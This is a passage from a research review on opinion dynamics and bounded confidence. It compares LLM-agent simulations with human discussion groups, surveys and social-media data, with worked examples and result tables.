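0.65 × own opinion + 0.05 × peer's opinion + 0.30 × 0.6,

where 0.6 is the default. The table gives the result for an agent at −1. In the last row, the agent ignores its peer and gives the extra 0.05 to its own opinion.

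| Peer | Distance | New opinion |
|---|---|---|
| At −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.50 |
| At +1 | 2.0 | −0.42 |
| Ignored | any | −0.52 |

The agent moves about half a point up the scale in every case, almost entirely because of the default. The most distant possible peer changes the result by 0.10 compared with no peer. In Probine and colleagues' data, the typical error in predicting an agent's next opinion was between 0.10 and 0.31.

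The effect of γ is smaller still, because γ only shifts influence from one neighbour to another. If this agent had both peers as neighbours, raising γ from zero to infinity would move the neighbours' average from 0.25 to −0.5 and change the agent's next opinion by 0.04. With the neighbour weight of Llama agents on gun control, the opinion would change by only 0.003. The typical prediction error for those agents was 0.24, so a researcher would need about 25,000 updates like this one to detect the change. The 24 discussions contain only about 7,000 updates, and most of those involve less extreme opinions.

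High values of γ are hard to estimate for another reason. If one neighbour is 0.5 closer than another, it already has 99% of the influence at γ = 10, so raising γ further changes almost nothing. For Llama agents on vaccines, the search for the best γ ended at 75, the highest value that Probine and colleagues allowed, so 75 is not a precise estimate. In the three cases for which they plotted the error against γ, the error varied by at most about 1% over the full range.

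A hard threshold can be easier to recover if the data are good enough. Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, simulated a version of Deffuant's model with known parameters and then tried to recover them. In their version, an encounter at distance d changes the two opinions with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−ρ(ε − d))),

where ρ sets how sharply influence drops at ε. They gave the estimation method the starting opinions, the value of μ, a list of who met whom, and the outcome of every encounter. The average error in ε was then only about 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1 (0.0005 of its length), even with ten simulated people.

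The fraction μ that people move was harder to recover. Borile and colleagues overestimated it by 10 to 15%, even when they knew ε. They suggest this is because only successful encounters carry information about μ, and these bring people closer together, which makes further success more likely. When both parameters were unknown, many different pairs of values fitted almost equally well in some regions of the parameter space.

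Estimating ε also requires encounters at distances close to the threshold. Suppose people influence each other at distances of 0.2 and 0.6 but not at 1.0 or 1.4. Any ε from 0.6 up to 1.0 (0.3 to 0.5 of the scale) then fits perfectly, and only encounters at distances between 0.6 and 1.0 can narrow that range. If the population later settles into camps at −0.6 and 0.6, all further encounters are at distance 0 or 1.2. These fit any ε below 1.2, so recording more of them does not narrow the range.

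Exchanges between agents who already agree are just as uninformative. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* estimated how stubborn each agent was, discarding every exchange in which the speaker and listener were within 0.05 of each other on the opinion scale. With GPT-5.4 mini, about 76% of exchanges remained usable. Without the pull towards the agents' starting opinions, the populations nearly reached consensus, only 12% of exchanges were usable, and the relative error in estimated stubbornness rose from 49% to 141%.

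Discussions among ordinary LLM agents are harder to analyse than either of these simulations. No log records whether an encounter succeeded, and researchers can't infer it from a change in opinion, because an agent's opinion changes from one post to the next either way. They also have to estimate the default at the same time as the threshold. The end state doesn't help them detect a threshold. With the weights in the worked example, agents move 30% of the way to the default in every step, so a population that started entirely at −1 would be at about 0.55 after ten steps, whether or not its members had a threshold.

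For these reasons, the small and uncertain values of γ are weak evidence about how agents treat distant opinions. Experiments that reassign both opinions for every exchange give much clearer evidence.

### What else the bias term may contain

Probine and colleagues caution that the bias term may combine the model's own stance with other effects, including those of the prompts and the method of measuring opinions. All nine default opinions lie on the agreeing side of the scale. The models may have favoured each of the three statements, or they may have tended to agree with any statement, as Llama 3.1 8B did in the two-agent dialogues. The equation has one term for both tendencies, so separating them would require discussions of the opposite statements.

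The prompts reminded agents before every post that their assigned opinion was their "stable perspective". Probine and colleagues note that these reminders may have affected the estimates of both bias and social influence. The agents drifted towards the default despite the reminders, which makes the low weight of starting opinions more striking.

The measurement could also have contributed to this drift. Until an agent publishes its first post, the program scores the sentence in the prompt that assigns its opinion. Suppose the sentence for a strong opponent scores −0.8, but posts that express the same opposition score only −0.4. The agent will then seem to become more moderate with its first post, although its opinion hasn't changed. If this happened more on one side than the other, the whole population would seem to drift.

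To check the scores, members of the research team rated 100 posts by Llama agents about climate change. Their ratings correlated moderately with the program's. The program recognised strong agreement well but was less reliable for sceptical posts, the ones that show whether opponents keep their views.

Neighbours may also have more influence than estimated. An agent read up to ten randomly chosen posts from its neighbours' whole history, whereas the equation uses the neighbours' current opinions. If an agent responded strongly to an old post whose author had since changed position, the equation would compare its response with the wrong opinion. Such errors usually make an influence look weaker than it is.

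### Why averaging fitted small groups so well

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* found that averaging models fit its agents' discussions closely, which seems to contradict these results. Groups of five agents discussed the question "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. The researchers chose a fictional subject so that the language models would have no strong default opinion. In every round, they also told the agents to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to an instruction to average.

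The equations were also more flexible. DeGroot's rule for five agents has 20 free weights, which the researchers estimated from 95 opinion values (five agents across 19 transitions between rounds).

With so much freedom, the weights can make a model bias look like influence between agents. Suppose five agents start at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, ignore each other and move 30% of the way towards a default of 0.5 in every round. DeGroot's rule fits this discussion perfectly if each of the other agents gives a weight of 0.7 to itself and 0.3 to the agent that started at 0.5. That agent never moves, because it is already at the default, so it looks like an influential leader. A second discussion in which no agent started at 0.5 would expose the mistake. Probine and colleagues' method guards against this because it fits the same few weights to many discussions with different starting opinions.

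A good fit can also come from quick agreement. Once all five agents hold the same opinion, every set of DeGroot weights predicts that nothing will change, and each further round adds an accurate prediction.

The estimated weights are relevant to bounded confidence in one experiment, where each of the five agents ran on a different language model. The Friedkin-Johnsen estimates don't support the researchers' conclusion that agents with extreme opinions tended to avoid those with very different views. Llama 3.3, which started at strongly negative, gave 27% of its weight to DeepSeek V3, which started at strongly positive, and none to Mistral Large, which started at negative. DeepSeek gave 66% to Mistral Large and none to the neutral Qwen2.5. Under DeGroot's rule and a slightly different prompt, DeepSeek instead gave 76% to Qwen2.5. The weights change too much between these two similar set-ups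 to be a reliable measure of which agents influence each other.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Agents may roughly average when they have no strong default and the prompt tells them to combine opinions, but return to their defaults when they discuss vaccines or gun control. To find out how much each difference matters, researchers could run the Noah discussion with Probine and colleagues' prompts and fit both discussions with the same equation.

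### Making assigned opinions last

If the default outweighs everything else, researchers can try to change it. The team that studied two-agent dialogues did this by fine-tuning, or further training an existing language model on a small set of examples. They sorted Telegram messages about climate change into five levels of agreement, took the 725 messages closest to each level, and trained a separate version of Mixtral on each set. The training adjusted 0.25% of the parameters.

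The default opinions of the resulting agents rose steadily with the opinions assigned to them. Agents that were meant to disagree strongly were now drawn towards disagreement, which the team did not find with any of the other models in this comparison. Interaction also tended to be stronger than with the original Mixtral. The team tested the method only on climate change, so it isn't clear how well it works for opinions on which there are fewer suitable messages.

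Changing the prompt seems to be a weaker remedy. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* tried three prompts. The most successful had agents answer twice, with the arguments for and against in a different order, and change their stance only if both answers moved in the same direction. The agents kept more variance than with the ordinary prompt in 65 to 84 of 108 runs, depending on the method and the series of runs. But this mostly delayed the loss of half the variance by about one round.

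Fine-tuning introduces a new difficulty for anyone who wants to find a confidence threshold, because different defaults can keep camps apart without one. Suppose half of a population has a default of −0.8 and the other half a default of +0.8, and everyone follows the equation from the worked example, with the average of all agents in place of the single peer. The two halves balance each other, so that average is 0. Each agent settles where

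x = 0.65x + 0.05 × 0 + 0.30 × (±0.8),

which gives two permanent camps at −0.69 and +0.69. A researcher would have to fit a separate default for each version of the model, and then check whether a peer's influence still falls to zero beyond some distance.

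## Human groups and their simulated counterparts

A mathematical model is useful for comparing people and agents when researchers can't compare them directly. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2026) made the direct comparison in *DEBATE* by recording discussions among groups of people and then having language models play every participant in the same discussions. Some of the team had also run the earlier experiments in which groups of ten agents tended to agree unless a prompt gave them a confirmation bias. Those experiments included no people, so they couldn't show whether the agents agreed more than people would.

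### The discussions and the copies

The data cover 2,832 US residents, whom the researchers recruited through the online platform Prolific and randomly divided into 708 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 statements, which the researchers chose because they divide people. Seven have a known answer, including the claim that the position of the planets at birth can influence personality. The other 100 come from international opinion surveys and include the statement that euthanasia can be justified.

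Participants first rated their agreement privately, from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree), and explained their rating. In each of three rounds, they wrote a short public post, read a partner's post and chatted with that partner for four minutes. The partner changed every round, so everyone met everyone else in the group once. At the end, participants gave another private opinion. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to rate the stance of the written messages on the same six-point scale. Its ratings agreed with human ones about 90% of the time.

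Each agent simulated one participant. Its prompt contained that person's age, income, religion, politics and other details, along with their first private rating, their reasons and their first post. The prompt also allowed the agent to change or keep its belief.

The researchers tested the copies in two ways. In next-message prediction, an agent reads the real conversation up to some point and writes what the participant would write next. The participant's real message then replaces the agent's, so mistakes don't build up. In the full simulation, the agents receive only the participants' starting information and write everything else themselves, so only this test shows what happens to a population of agents.

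The first version of the study, from October 2025, compared six models on the statements with known answers. The table gives the average difference, in points on the six-point scale, between the stance of an agent's message and that of the person it copied.

| Model | Next message | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B | 1.20 | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.22 | 1.33 |
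| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.17 | 1.26 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.16 | 1.30 |

One point is a fifth of the scale. Most of the error was already present when the agents read real human conversations, and letting them talk to each other added only 0.09 to 0.27 points. But errors of similar size can have very different effects on a group. Errors that scatter in all directions leave the group as divided as before, while errors that all move opinions toward the middle make the disagreement disappear.

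### How much disagreement disappeared

Chuang and colleagues measure convergence by the change in the standard deviation of a group's opinions. Their revised study covers seven models, and the table gives the changes for three of them in the full simulation, before fine-tuning. The researchers later used the same two sets of groups to test fine-tuned models.

| Test set | Opinions | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 4B | Mistral 7B |
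|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen groups | Posts | −0.085 | −0.179 | −0.326 | −0.348 |
| Unseen groups | Private | −0.096 | −0.345 | −0.579 | −0.476 |
| Unseen topics | Posts | −0.113 | −0.101 | −0.458 | −0.556 |
| Unseen topics | Private | −0.081 | −0.468 | −0.673 | −0.624 |

The agents' private opinions converged 3.6 to 8.3 times as much as people's. Their posts also converged more than people's by a similar margin, except those of Llama agents in the unseen-topics set, which converged slightly less.

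Llama agents also converged more than people when human annotators, rather than GPT-5 mini, rated the messages. In the 20 groups they rated, the standard deviation of private opinions fell by 0.11 among people and by 0.33 among the agents. The difference also appeared with another measure of spread. In 39 groups, the average distance between two members' private opinions rose by 0.02 points among people and fell by 0.44 among the agents. The agents still converged at different sampling temperatures, which set how random the model's choice of words is.

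A second dataset shows the same tendency. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) had agents replay human discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle about testing a rule. Members of the simulated groups agreed on a final answer more often than members of the human groups, even after the researchers excluded silent participants and matched participation levels between the simulated and human groups.

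The figures in the table may include convergence that happened without discussion. They compare the agents' final opinions with the participants' starting ones, so a copy that never properly adopted its assigned opinion would add to the apparent effect of the discussion. Solo runs like those in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* would show how much of the loss in DEBATE arose this way.

One of the team's checks suggests that agents' opinions converge less when they remember the opinions they were assigned. When the team removed the first rating, the reasons and the first post from the memory of GPT-4o mini agents, the fall in standard deviation grew from 0.28 to 0.57 for posts and from 0.32 to 0.59 for private opinions. Without this information, the agents had little except their demographic profiles to make them disagree, so the model bias that others have estimated could have more influence.

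### Whether agents listen to their partners more than people do

Agents could converge too much because they follow their partners too readily or because they drift towards the middle whoever they talk to. The October 2025 version examined both explanations with GPT-4o mini. The table shows how the change in a participant's opinion correlates with two other quantities. "Partner" means the participant's partner in the first round.

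| Change compared with | People, posts | Agents, posts | People, private | Agents, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own starting opinion | −0.42 | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.63 |
| Partner's opinion minus own | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

Chuang and colleagues conclude that agents move to the middle more than people do and are more open to influence. The evidence that they are more open to influence is weaker than it looks, because the gap between two opinions depends partly on the participant's own. Someone who starts at 6 can only meet partners at or below 6, so if they drift down for any reason, they will seem to follow the partner.

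A rough calculation can separate the two. If the opinions of partners are unrelated and equally spread, the correlation between a participant's change and the partner's opinion alone is

r(partner) = √2 · r(gap) + r(own).

This gives 0.12 for people and 0.18 for agents in posts, and 0.13 for people and 0.12 for agents in private opinions. The assumption holds only approximately, since people who discuss the same statement may lean the same way. But the correlations are compatible with agents responding to a partner no more than people do, at least in private, and converging mainly because they return to the middle.

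The average opinion also moved differently. In the 39 human groups, it fell by 0.24 points in posts and 0.36 in private. Among Llama agents, it fell by 0.02 in posts and rose by 0.14 in private. People shifted somewhat in a common direction but kept most of their disagreement, while the agents lost much of theirs with little change in their average opinion.

In conversations between a person and a chatbot, the chatbot's opinion shifts more than the person's. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports that talking to a chatbot changed people's opinions by only 0.12 points more than reading fixed statements did, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.48), while the chatbots moved clearly towards the opposite stance. Both sides took part in the same exchange, so an unusually persuasive topic can't explain why the chatbots moved more. However, a chatbot talking to a user has a different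 role from an agent told to play a particular person.

### What training on human discussions repaired

If agents converge too much, researchers can train them on messages from people who converge less. Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned three models to write the next message in a human discussion. They trained Llama on about 17,000 messages for the test on unseen groups, whose topics also appeared in the training data, and on about 15,000 for the test on unseen topics. The table repeats the human figures and gives the agents' convergence after training.

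| Test set | Opinions | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen groups | Posts | −0.085 | −0.106 | −0.145 | −0.118 |
| Unseen groups | Private | −0.096 | −0.062 | −0.080 | −0.222 |
| Unseen topics | Posts | −0.113 | −0.083 | −0.265 | −0.252 |
| Unseen topics | Private | −0.081 | −0.116 | −0.298 | −0.201 |

On familiar topics, training removed most of the excess convergence, and in private the Llama and Qwen agents converged slightly less than people. On new topics, Qwen and Mistral agents still converged more than twice as much as people. This suggests that the models learned partly how people discuss and partly what people think about particular statements. The results for new topics are the relevant ones for a researcher who wants to simulate a debate that hasn't happened yet.

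The agents also became better copies of individuals. Before training, their private opinions were 1.5 to 1.8 points away from those of the people they copied; afterwards they were 1.0 to 1.3 points away. The trained agents stayed at the ends of the scale more often, as people do, whereas the untrained models had gathered in the middle categories.

Agents that matched the average convergence did not match each group. After training, the typical error in predicting how much a particular group's private opinions would converge fell from 0.77–0.86 to 0.56–0.72, still several times the average human change. For posts on unseen topics, the error of Mistral agents rose slightly, from 0.79 to 0.81. Part of this error is unavoidable in groups of four, because one person moving one step can change the spread of opinions considerably. If a group's opinions are 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the last person moves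 to 4, the standard deviation falls from 1.12 to 0.83, a drop three times the average change.

The researchers also saved each model at several stages of training and kept the version that best predicted messages from the test groups. This makes the fine-tuned models look better than they would on entirely new groups, but probably only slightly, because there were so few versions to choose from.

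In one example, fine-tuning gave a simulated participant the right final opinion but not a realistic conversation. The real participant distrusted the news media and rated the statement that news organisations report well on government leaders at 1, both before and after three conversations. The Llama copy without fine-tuning discussed transparency and watchdogs with its partners and ended at 6. The fine-tuned copy stayed at 1, but in the second round it and its partner repeated nearly the same sentence about "tumultuous" times back and forth.

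### One response function for people and their copies

These discussions could provide an influence-response function measured in the same way for people and agents, which experiments have so far lacked. Chuang and colleagues come close to measuring one. For both people and agents, they plot the change in each participant's opinion against its initial distance from the first partner's opinion, and summarise each plot by how consistently the change rises with the distance. This relationship was strongest in the agents that converged too much. The study does not fit a confidence threshold or compare people and agents at each distance.

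The October 2025 version reported that changes in opinion were unrelated to the absolute distance between partners. However, the analysis counted movement up the scale as positive and movement down as negative, so when two partners moved towards each other, their changes cancelled out. The result is therefore not evidence against bounded confidence.

The revised version also fits DeGroot's rule to the people. With α as the weight of a participant's own opinion, the rule for posts is

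new post = α · own post + (1 − α) · first partner's post.

The best α was about 0.86. For private opinions, which the rule moves towards the partner's posts, the best α was about 0.92 per round, so a person at 2 whose partner keeps posting at 5 would end at about 2.6 after three rounds. With only these two numbers, the rule can predict opinions about as well as the language models. But it uses each person's first partner in every round, although people changed partners. An α of 0.86 could mean that everyone moves 14% of the way towards any partner, or that people move further towards partners with similar opinions and ignore those whose opinions are distant.

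Randomly assigning people to groups allows a better analysis. Among people who start with the same opinion on a topic, chance determines how far their partner's opinion is from theirs. Any drift to the middle should then be the same whoever they meet, so it cancels out when the researcher compares them. Suppose people whose first post is at 2 drift up by 0.3 points and also move 10% of the way to their partner's opinion. The table gives their average second post with a threshold of 2 points (0.4 of the scale) and without one.

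| Partner's first post | Distance | Share of the scale | Second post, threshold | Second post, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

If people ignore distant partners, those who start at 2 and meet someone at 6 will end up in the same place as those who start at 2 and meet someone at 2. With opinions spread evenly, each of the 36 combinations of own and partner's opinion would contain about 79 people. If second posts vary by about one point for unrelated reasons, the average of 79 posts has a standard error of 0.11, which is small enough to detect a difference of 0.4 but too large to trace the whole curve for each starting opinion. The researcher would have to pool starting opinions and allow for differences between topics, since distant partners are more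 common on topics that split people evenly.

The second post is the right one to use because participants have talked to three people by the time they give their final private opinion, which makes the effect of any one distance hard to isolate.

The copies allow an unusually close comparison because, in the full simulation, they start from the participants' own first posts. Each copy therefore begins its first conversation exactly as far from its partner as the person did. Next-message prediction also gives the agent the real conversation. If agents move too far only in the full simulation, the cause is probably what their simulated partners write. If they also move too far after reading human partners, the cause is how they respond. Researchers could also pair a copy with partners at every distance in turn, which they can't do with a person.

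### Four strangers for half an hour

A human response curve from these data would describe a narrow situation. Chuang and colleagues present the benchmark as a test of short online discussions, not of society as a whole. Everyone in a group meets everyone else, so nobody can retreat into an echo chamber, and four people are too few to form several sizeable camps. The sessions lasted 25 to 30 minutes, so the data can't show whether opinion changes last or whether repeated arguments would eventually sway someone who resisted the first.

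The six-point scale is also too coarse to distinguish a confidence threshold of 0.21 of its length from one of 0.39, although the outcome typically changes from two camps to consensus between those values.

Dropout could distort the human figures, because the researchers kept only groups in which all four members finished and wrote something relevant in every phase. If people who dislike being contradicted tend to leave, those who remain are more open than average, and the true difference between people and agents is larger than reported. Agents can't leave, but they sometimes write unusable text. The comparison of Llama before and after training covers 121 groups for posts but only 109 for private opinions.

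Politeness could have a similar effect if strangers pretend to agree. The private ratings guard against this because partners never saw them, and these ratings converged about as little as the posts did. Participants also weren't always polite, and in the discussion about news organisations, one called the other "blind or a moron". For all three untrained models, private opinions converged more than posts, the opposite of what politeness would produce. But an agent's private opinion is its answer to another prompt, so the distinction between private opinions and posts may mean little for agents.

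The exact convergence figures come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so they may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

### Why excess agreement matters for fragmentation

Fragmentation depends on whether disagreement survives repeated contact, so a moderate error in simulating one discussion can grow large over several. Suppose opinions start with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and each session removes a fixed share of that spread. With the private figures for unseen groups, people would lose 7% per session and untrained Qwen agents 45%. After five sessions, people would keep 68% of their disagreement and the agents 5%. People's opinions may well settle after the first session, which would make the difference larger. A researcher who used such agents to test a new way of recommending posts could conclude that it produced a consensus the agents would have reached anyway.

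A confirmation bias in the prompt, or a threshold in the code, could be adjusted until the agents lose as much disagreement as people do, but opposite rules can produce the same loss. Suppose four people hold opinions 1, 3, 4 and 6. If the middle two meet at 3.5 and everyone ignores more distant opinions, the standard deviation falls from 1.80 to 1.77. It falls by the same amount if everyone considers all the opinions and moves 2% of the way to the average. With further discussion, people following the first rule stay in three groups, while those following the second slowly approach consensus.

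## Comparison with survey and social-media data

Modellers use bounded confidence to explain why whole societies stay divided for years, an explanation that a half-hour conversation among four strangers can't test. Surveys and social-media records cover longer periods and far more people. Researchers have compared both bounded-confidence models and LLM agents with such data, though rarely in the same study.

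In 2014 the sociologist Edmund Chattoe-Brown criticised modellers of attitudes for not comparing their simulations with data such as opinion polls. Researchers have written hundreds of articles in 20 years on bounded-confidence models alone, as Liu, Mäs and colleagues note in *Job Done?* (2023).

### Reproducing one survey and predicting the next

Every two years, the European Social Survey asks people in many countries about their attitudes, often on a scale from 0 to 10. Gestefeld and Lorenz (2023), in *Calibrating an Opinion Dynamics Model to Empirical Opinion Distributions and Transitions*, fitted a model to 1,235 distributions of answers to the survey's seven questions about trust in institutions. In the model, people influence each other in random pairs and sometimes change their opinions independently. The model also includes motivated cognition, a generalisation of bounded confidence.

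Gestefeld and Lorenz's model reproduced most of the distributions closely, and motivated cognition was crucial to this. The model also agreed well with data on individuals from the Swiss Household Panel, which asks the same people every year how much they trust the government. This is the best support outside the laboratory for something like bounded confidence. But Gestefeld and Lorenz adjusted the parameters to fit the distributions, so the close match was not a prediction.

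Predicting later answers is harder. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, fitted four models to early waves of the European Social Survey and tested them on later ones. Two were the Deffuant and Hegselmann-Krause models, and the other two include more psychological detail. Each model started from the real answers in one wave and predicted the distribution in the next. The error was the average distance that opinions would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. If E is a model's total error and E₀ is the error from assuming that nothing changes, the model's score is

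V = 1 − E/E₀.

The researchers chose six questions on which opinions had moved noticeably, including attitudes to immigration in the UK, satisfaction with democracy in Finland and happiness in Portugal. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction no better than assuming no change scores 0. All four models scored around 0.

The fitted models had in effect frozen, because the best available parameters kept everyone's opinion constant over time. In the Deffuant model, for example, the fitting program could achieve this by setting ε close to zero or by letting hardly anyone meet. An ε close to zero doesn't mean that people ignore one another. Neighbouring answers on a scale from 0 to 10 are 0.1 of the scale apart, so any ε below 0.1 freezes the Hegselmann-Krause model if the answers enter it unchanged. In a Deffuant model without meetings, every ε fits equally well.

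The method could have detected bounded confidence if the effect had been strong enough. When Moor-Smith and Carpentras generated artificial surveys with the Deffuant and Hegselmann-Krause models, the same procedure recovered the dynamics, even with a little noise. Real surveys may contain more noise. To qualify, a question needed a total change of at least 0.3 of the scale over all eleven waves, which is an average of 0.03 from one wave to the next. If 1,500 different people answer each time, sampling alone produces a change of about 0.01 between waves. Elections, economic crises and generational replacement also change the answers, and bounded-confidence models include none of these.

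Each wave also questions different people, so the survey doesn't show who changed their mind. If half of the respondents answer 3 and half answer 7 in both waves, everyone could have kept their opinion or everyone could have switched sides. A bounded-confidence model with a small ε allows only the first, but the survey results would be the same in both cases. Moor-Smith and Carpentras acknowledge that separate samples are an imperfect substitute for following the same people.

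The answer scale also complicates the comparison. Gestefeld and Lorenz report that their model failed to reproduce people with extreme or neutral attitudes, but part of the neutral group may come from how people use numbers. On a scale from 1 to 10, the midpoint is 5.5, yet Starnini and colleagues report that many respondents seem to treat 5 as the middle. A researcher who took peaks at 0, 5 and 10 for three camps could fit a confidence threshold to them even if the peaks had nothing to do with influence. Basic bounded-confidence models that start from an even spread of opinions wouldn't produce the peaks at 0 and 10, because people at the ends of the scale can only move inwards.

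### Why similar thresholds can give different outcomes

As ε increases, a population can reach consensus, lose it and then regain it, so similar values of ε can lead to different end states. This makes ε harder to estimate from a population's end state. Hegselmann and Krause's original analysis suggested that similar values lead to similar end states, which Hegselmann (2023) now calls a mistake in *Bounded Confidence Revisited*.

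This can happen with as few as eight people. Suppose five of them hold opinion 0 and the other three hold 0.25, 0.5 and 0.95. The Hegselmann-Krause rule gives these results:

| ε | End state |
|---|---|
| 0.48 | All eight agree at 0.18 |
| 0.50 | Seven agree at 0.12 and one stays at 0.73 |
| 0.52 | All eight agree at 0.17 |

With a threshold of 0.50, the person in the middle is influenced by the five people at 0 from the start and drops to 0.21 in one round. The person at 0.95 moves only to 0.73, which leaves a gap between the two slightly wider than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.48, the five people at 0 don't influence the middle person at first, so that person stays between the two sides long enough to bring them together. With a threshold of 0.52, the middle person drops just as far as at 0.50, but the person who started at 0.95 stays within the threshold.

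A researcher who tried only ε = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would find disagreement at 0.4 and 0.5 and consensus at 0.6, but would miss the consensus at 0.48. Hegselmann describes an algorithm that finds every value of ε at which the process changes for a given set of starting opinions. It requires exact fractions because the slightest rounding error can add or remove a link. In the example, the middle person hears the five others at ε = 0.50 only because the distance is exactly 0.5. People round survey answers to whole points, which makes them far less precise than these fractions.

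### Estimates from social-media platforms

Social-media data also include the connections between people. In *The drivers of online polarization*, Valensise, Cinelli and Quattrociocchi (2022) used such data to fit a model related to bounded confidence. Its 5,000 simulated users have an average of six contacts each. Each user sees only contacts whose opinions fall within a window around their own, and moves 30% of the way towards the average of those opinions. The window can shift towards the nearer end of the opinion scale, so that users see mostly opinions more extreme than theirs. Ties to contacts inside the window grow stronger, and the others weaken.

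The researchers ran 900 parameter combinations and compared the results with data on vaccine discussions on Facebook, abortion discussions on Twitter, and political or news content on Reddit and Gab. The comparison used the joint distribution of users' and their contacts' opinions, which shows whether users are surrounded by like-minded people. The best fits for Twitter had a narrow confidence window, while those for Facebook had a relatively wide one, a strong shift and strong reinforcement of ties.

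Many parameter combinations fitted almost equally well, so Valensise and colleagues describe each platform by the best 5% instead of a single estimate. For Reddit and Gab, the assumed starting opinions mattered most, which leaves little for influence to explain. The researchers also selected the parameters and judged the fit on the same data, with no separate test.

A rival model by Baumann and colleagues also matched the platform data well, except for the extreme polarisation on Facebook. In that model, people are more likely to meet others with similar opinions, but they respond to everyone they meet. The fits therefore don't show that users have a confidence threshold.

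Kozitsin (2020), in *Opinion Dynamics of Online Social Network Users*, instead tracked individuals, using data on 1.66 million users of VKontakte, Russia's most popular social network, from February, July and December 2018. An algorithm used the bloggers and public pages each user followed to estimate their attitude to President Putin, from 0 for strong opponents to 1 for staunch supporters. Kozitsin then checked whether changes of more than 0.05 went towards or away from the average opinion of the user's friends.

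Contrary to bounded confidence, people were generally more likely to move towards their friends' opinions when those opinions were further from their own, although in some cases the likelihood fell again near the ends of the scale. Movement away from friends also became more likely with distance. About 60% of the 147,344 opinion changes in the first period were towards friends, as were 58% of the 84,210 changes in the second.

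The movements away from friends are weak evidence of repulsion. If the 40% of changes that went away from friends in the first period were random, and random changes go in either direction equally often, another 40% should have gone towards friends by chance. Friends' influence would then account for only the remaining 20%. A presidential election in that period also gave users other reasons to change their opinions. Kozitsin offers an explanation of the results that involves neither attraction nor repulsion.

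Opinions are also difficult to measure. Starnini and colleagues caution that behavioural data may give only indirect or biased information about them. An opponent of the government who starts following official pages to monitor them would seem to have moved towards its supporters, even if only that person's exposure had changed. A score near 0.5 is also ambiguous, since it can belong to someone who follows both sides or someone who follows no political accounts. Posts have similar weaknesses, because people may write what their followers want to read, and those who never post leave no record of what they think.

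### How a feed can imitate a threshold

The window in Valensise and colleagues' model represents what the platform's algorithm shows users, not what they are willing to consider. But the equations are close to those of a bounded-confidence model, so a researcher who sees only the resulting opinions can easily confuse the two mechanisms.

Suppose everyone moves 30% of the way towards any opinion they read, however distant, but the feed hides posts from friends whose opinions are more than 0.2 from the user's own. A researcher knows who is friends with whom but not which posts anyone saw. The table shows the results for users with a single friend.

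| Distance of the friend | Feed shows the friend's posts | Movement the researcher observes | Movement if the user read the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | No | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | No | 0 | 0.24 |

The observed movements seem to show a confidence threshold of 0.2, although nobody in this population has one. If the platform changed its feed to show users more distant opinions, the users in this example would move closer together, whereas people with such a threshold would be unaffected by them. A researcher who told LLM agents to ignore opinions more than 0.2 away could therefore reproduce the past movements and still be wrong about the new feed's effect.

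Users also choose what they see. Garimella and Smith (2021), in *Political Polarization in Online News Consumption*, analysed the browsing histories of tens of thousands of people and found that they spent much longer on visits to news sites that shared their political leaning. The links between sites didn't fully explain this pattern. Many users might therefore keep avoiding the other side even if a platform stopped filtering.

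Researchers can separate exposure from response only if they know what each user read. Even then, people who choose to read opposing views may be unusually open to persuasion, so random variation in the feed would give clearer evidence.

### Agents tested on platform data

LLM agents can read and write posts, which might help them reproduce online discussions better than equations do. Gu, Luo and colleagues tested this in *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties* (2026), using about 1,000 active users from each of three datasets. Two contain tweets, one about COVID-19 vaccination and the other about the war in Ukraine. The third contains Bluesky posts about the 2024 US election.

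In each step, a randomly chosen agent reads a few posts and writes a new one that fits the user's earlier posts. With probability p, it also drops one contact and chooses a replacement. In the simplest version, it chooses from five random candidates. For comparison, the researchers used an equation in which users move towards their contacts' opinions and replace dissimilar contacts with similar ones. After 2,000 steps, they compared the simulated networks with the real ones.

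The table gives the errors for three network properties. Modularity measures how clearly a network divides into communities, assortativity measures how strongly users connect with others of the same stance, and path length is the typical number of links between two users. The last row for each dataset gives the share of correct predictions among users who actually changed their stance.

| Dataset | Measure | Random changes | Equation | Five language models |
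|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Modularity error | 0.116 | 0.064 | 0.026–0.029 |
| COVID-19 | Assortativity error | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.029–0.033 |
| COVID-19 | Path length error | 0.429 | 0.295 | 0.248–0.258 |
| COVID-19 | New stance correct | 33% | 34% | 34–40% |
| Ukraine | Modularity error | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.019–0.023 |
| Ukraine | Assortativity error | 0.191 | 0.091 | 0.077–0.084 |
| Ukraine | Path length error | 0.208 | 0.132 | 0.051–0.068 |
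| Ukraine | New stance correct | 33% | 41% | 39–46% |
| Bluesky | Modularity error | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.016–0.024 |
| Bluesky | Assortativity error | 0.101 | 0.002 | 0.006–0.013 |
| Bluesky | Path length error | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.036–0.044 |
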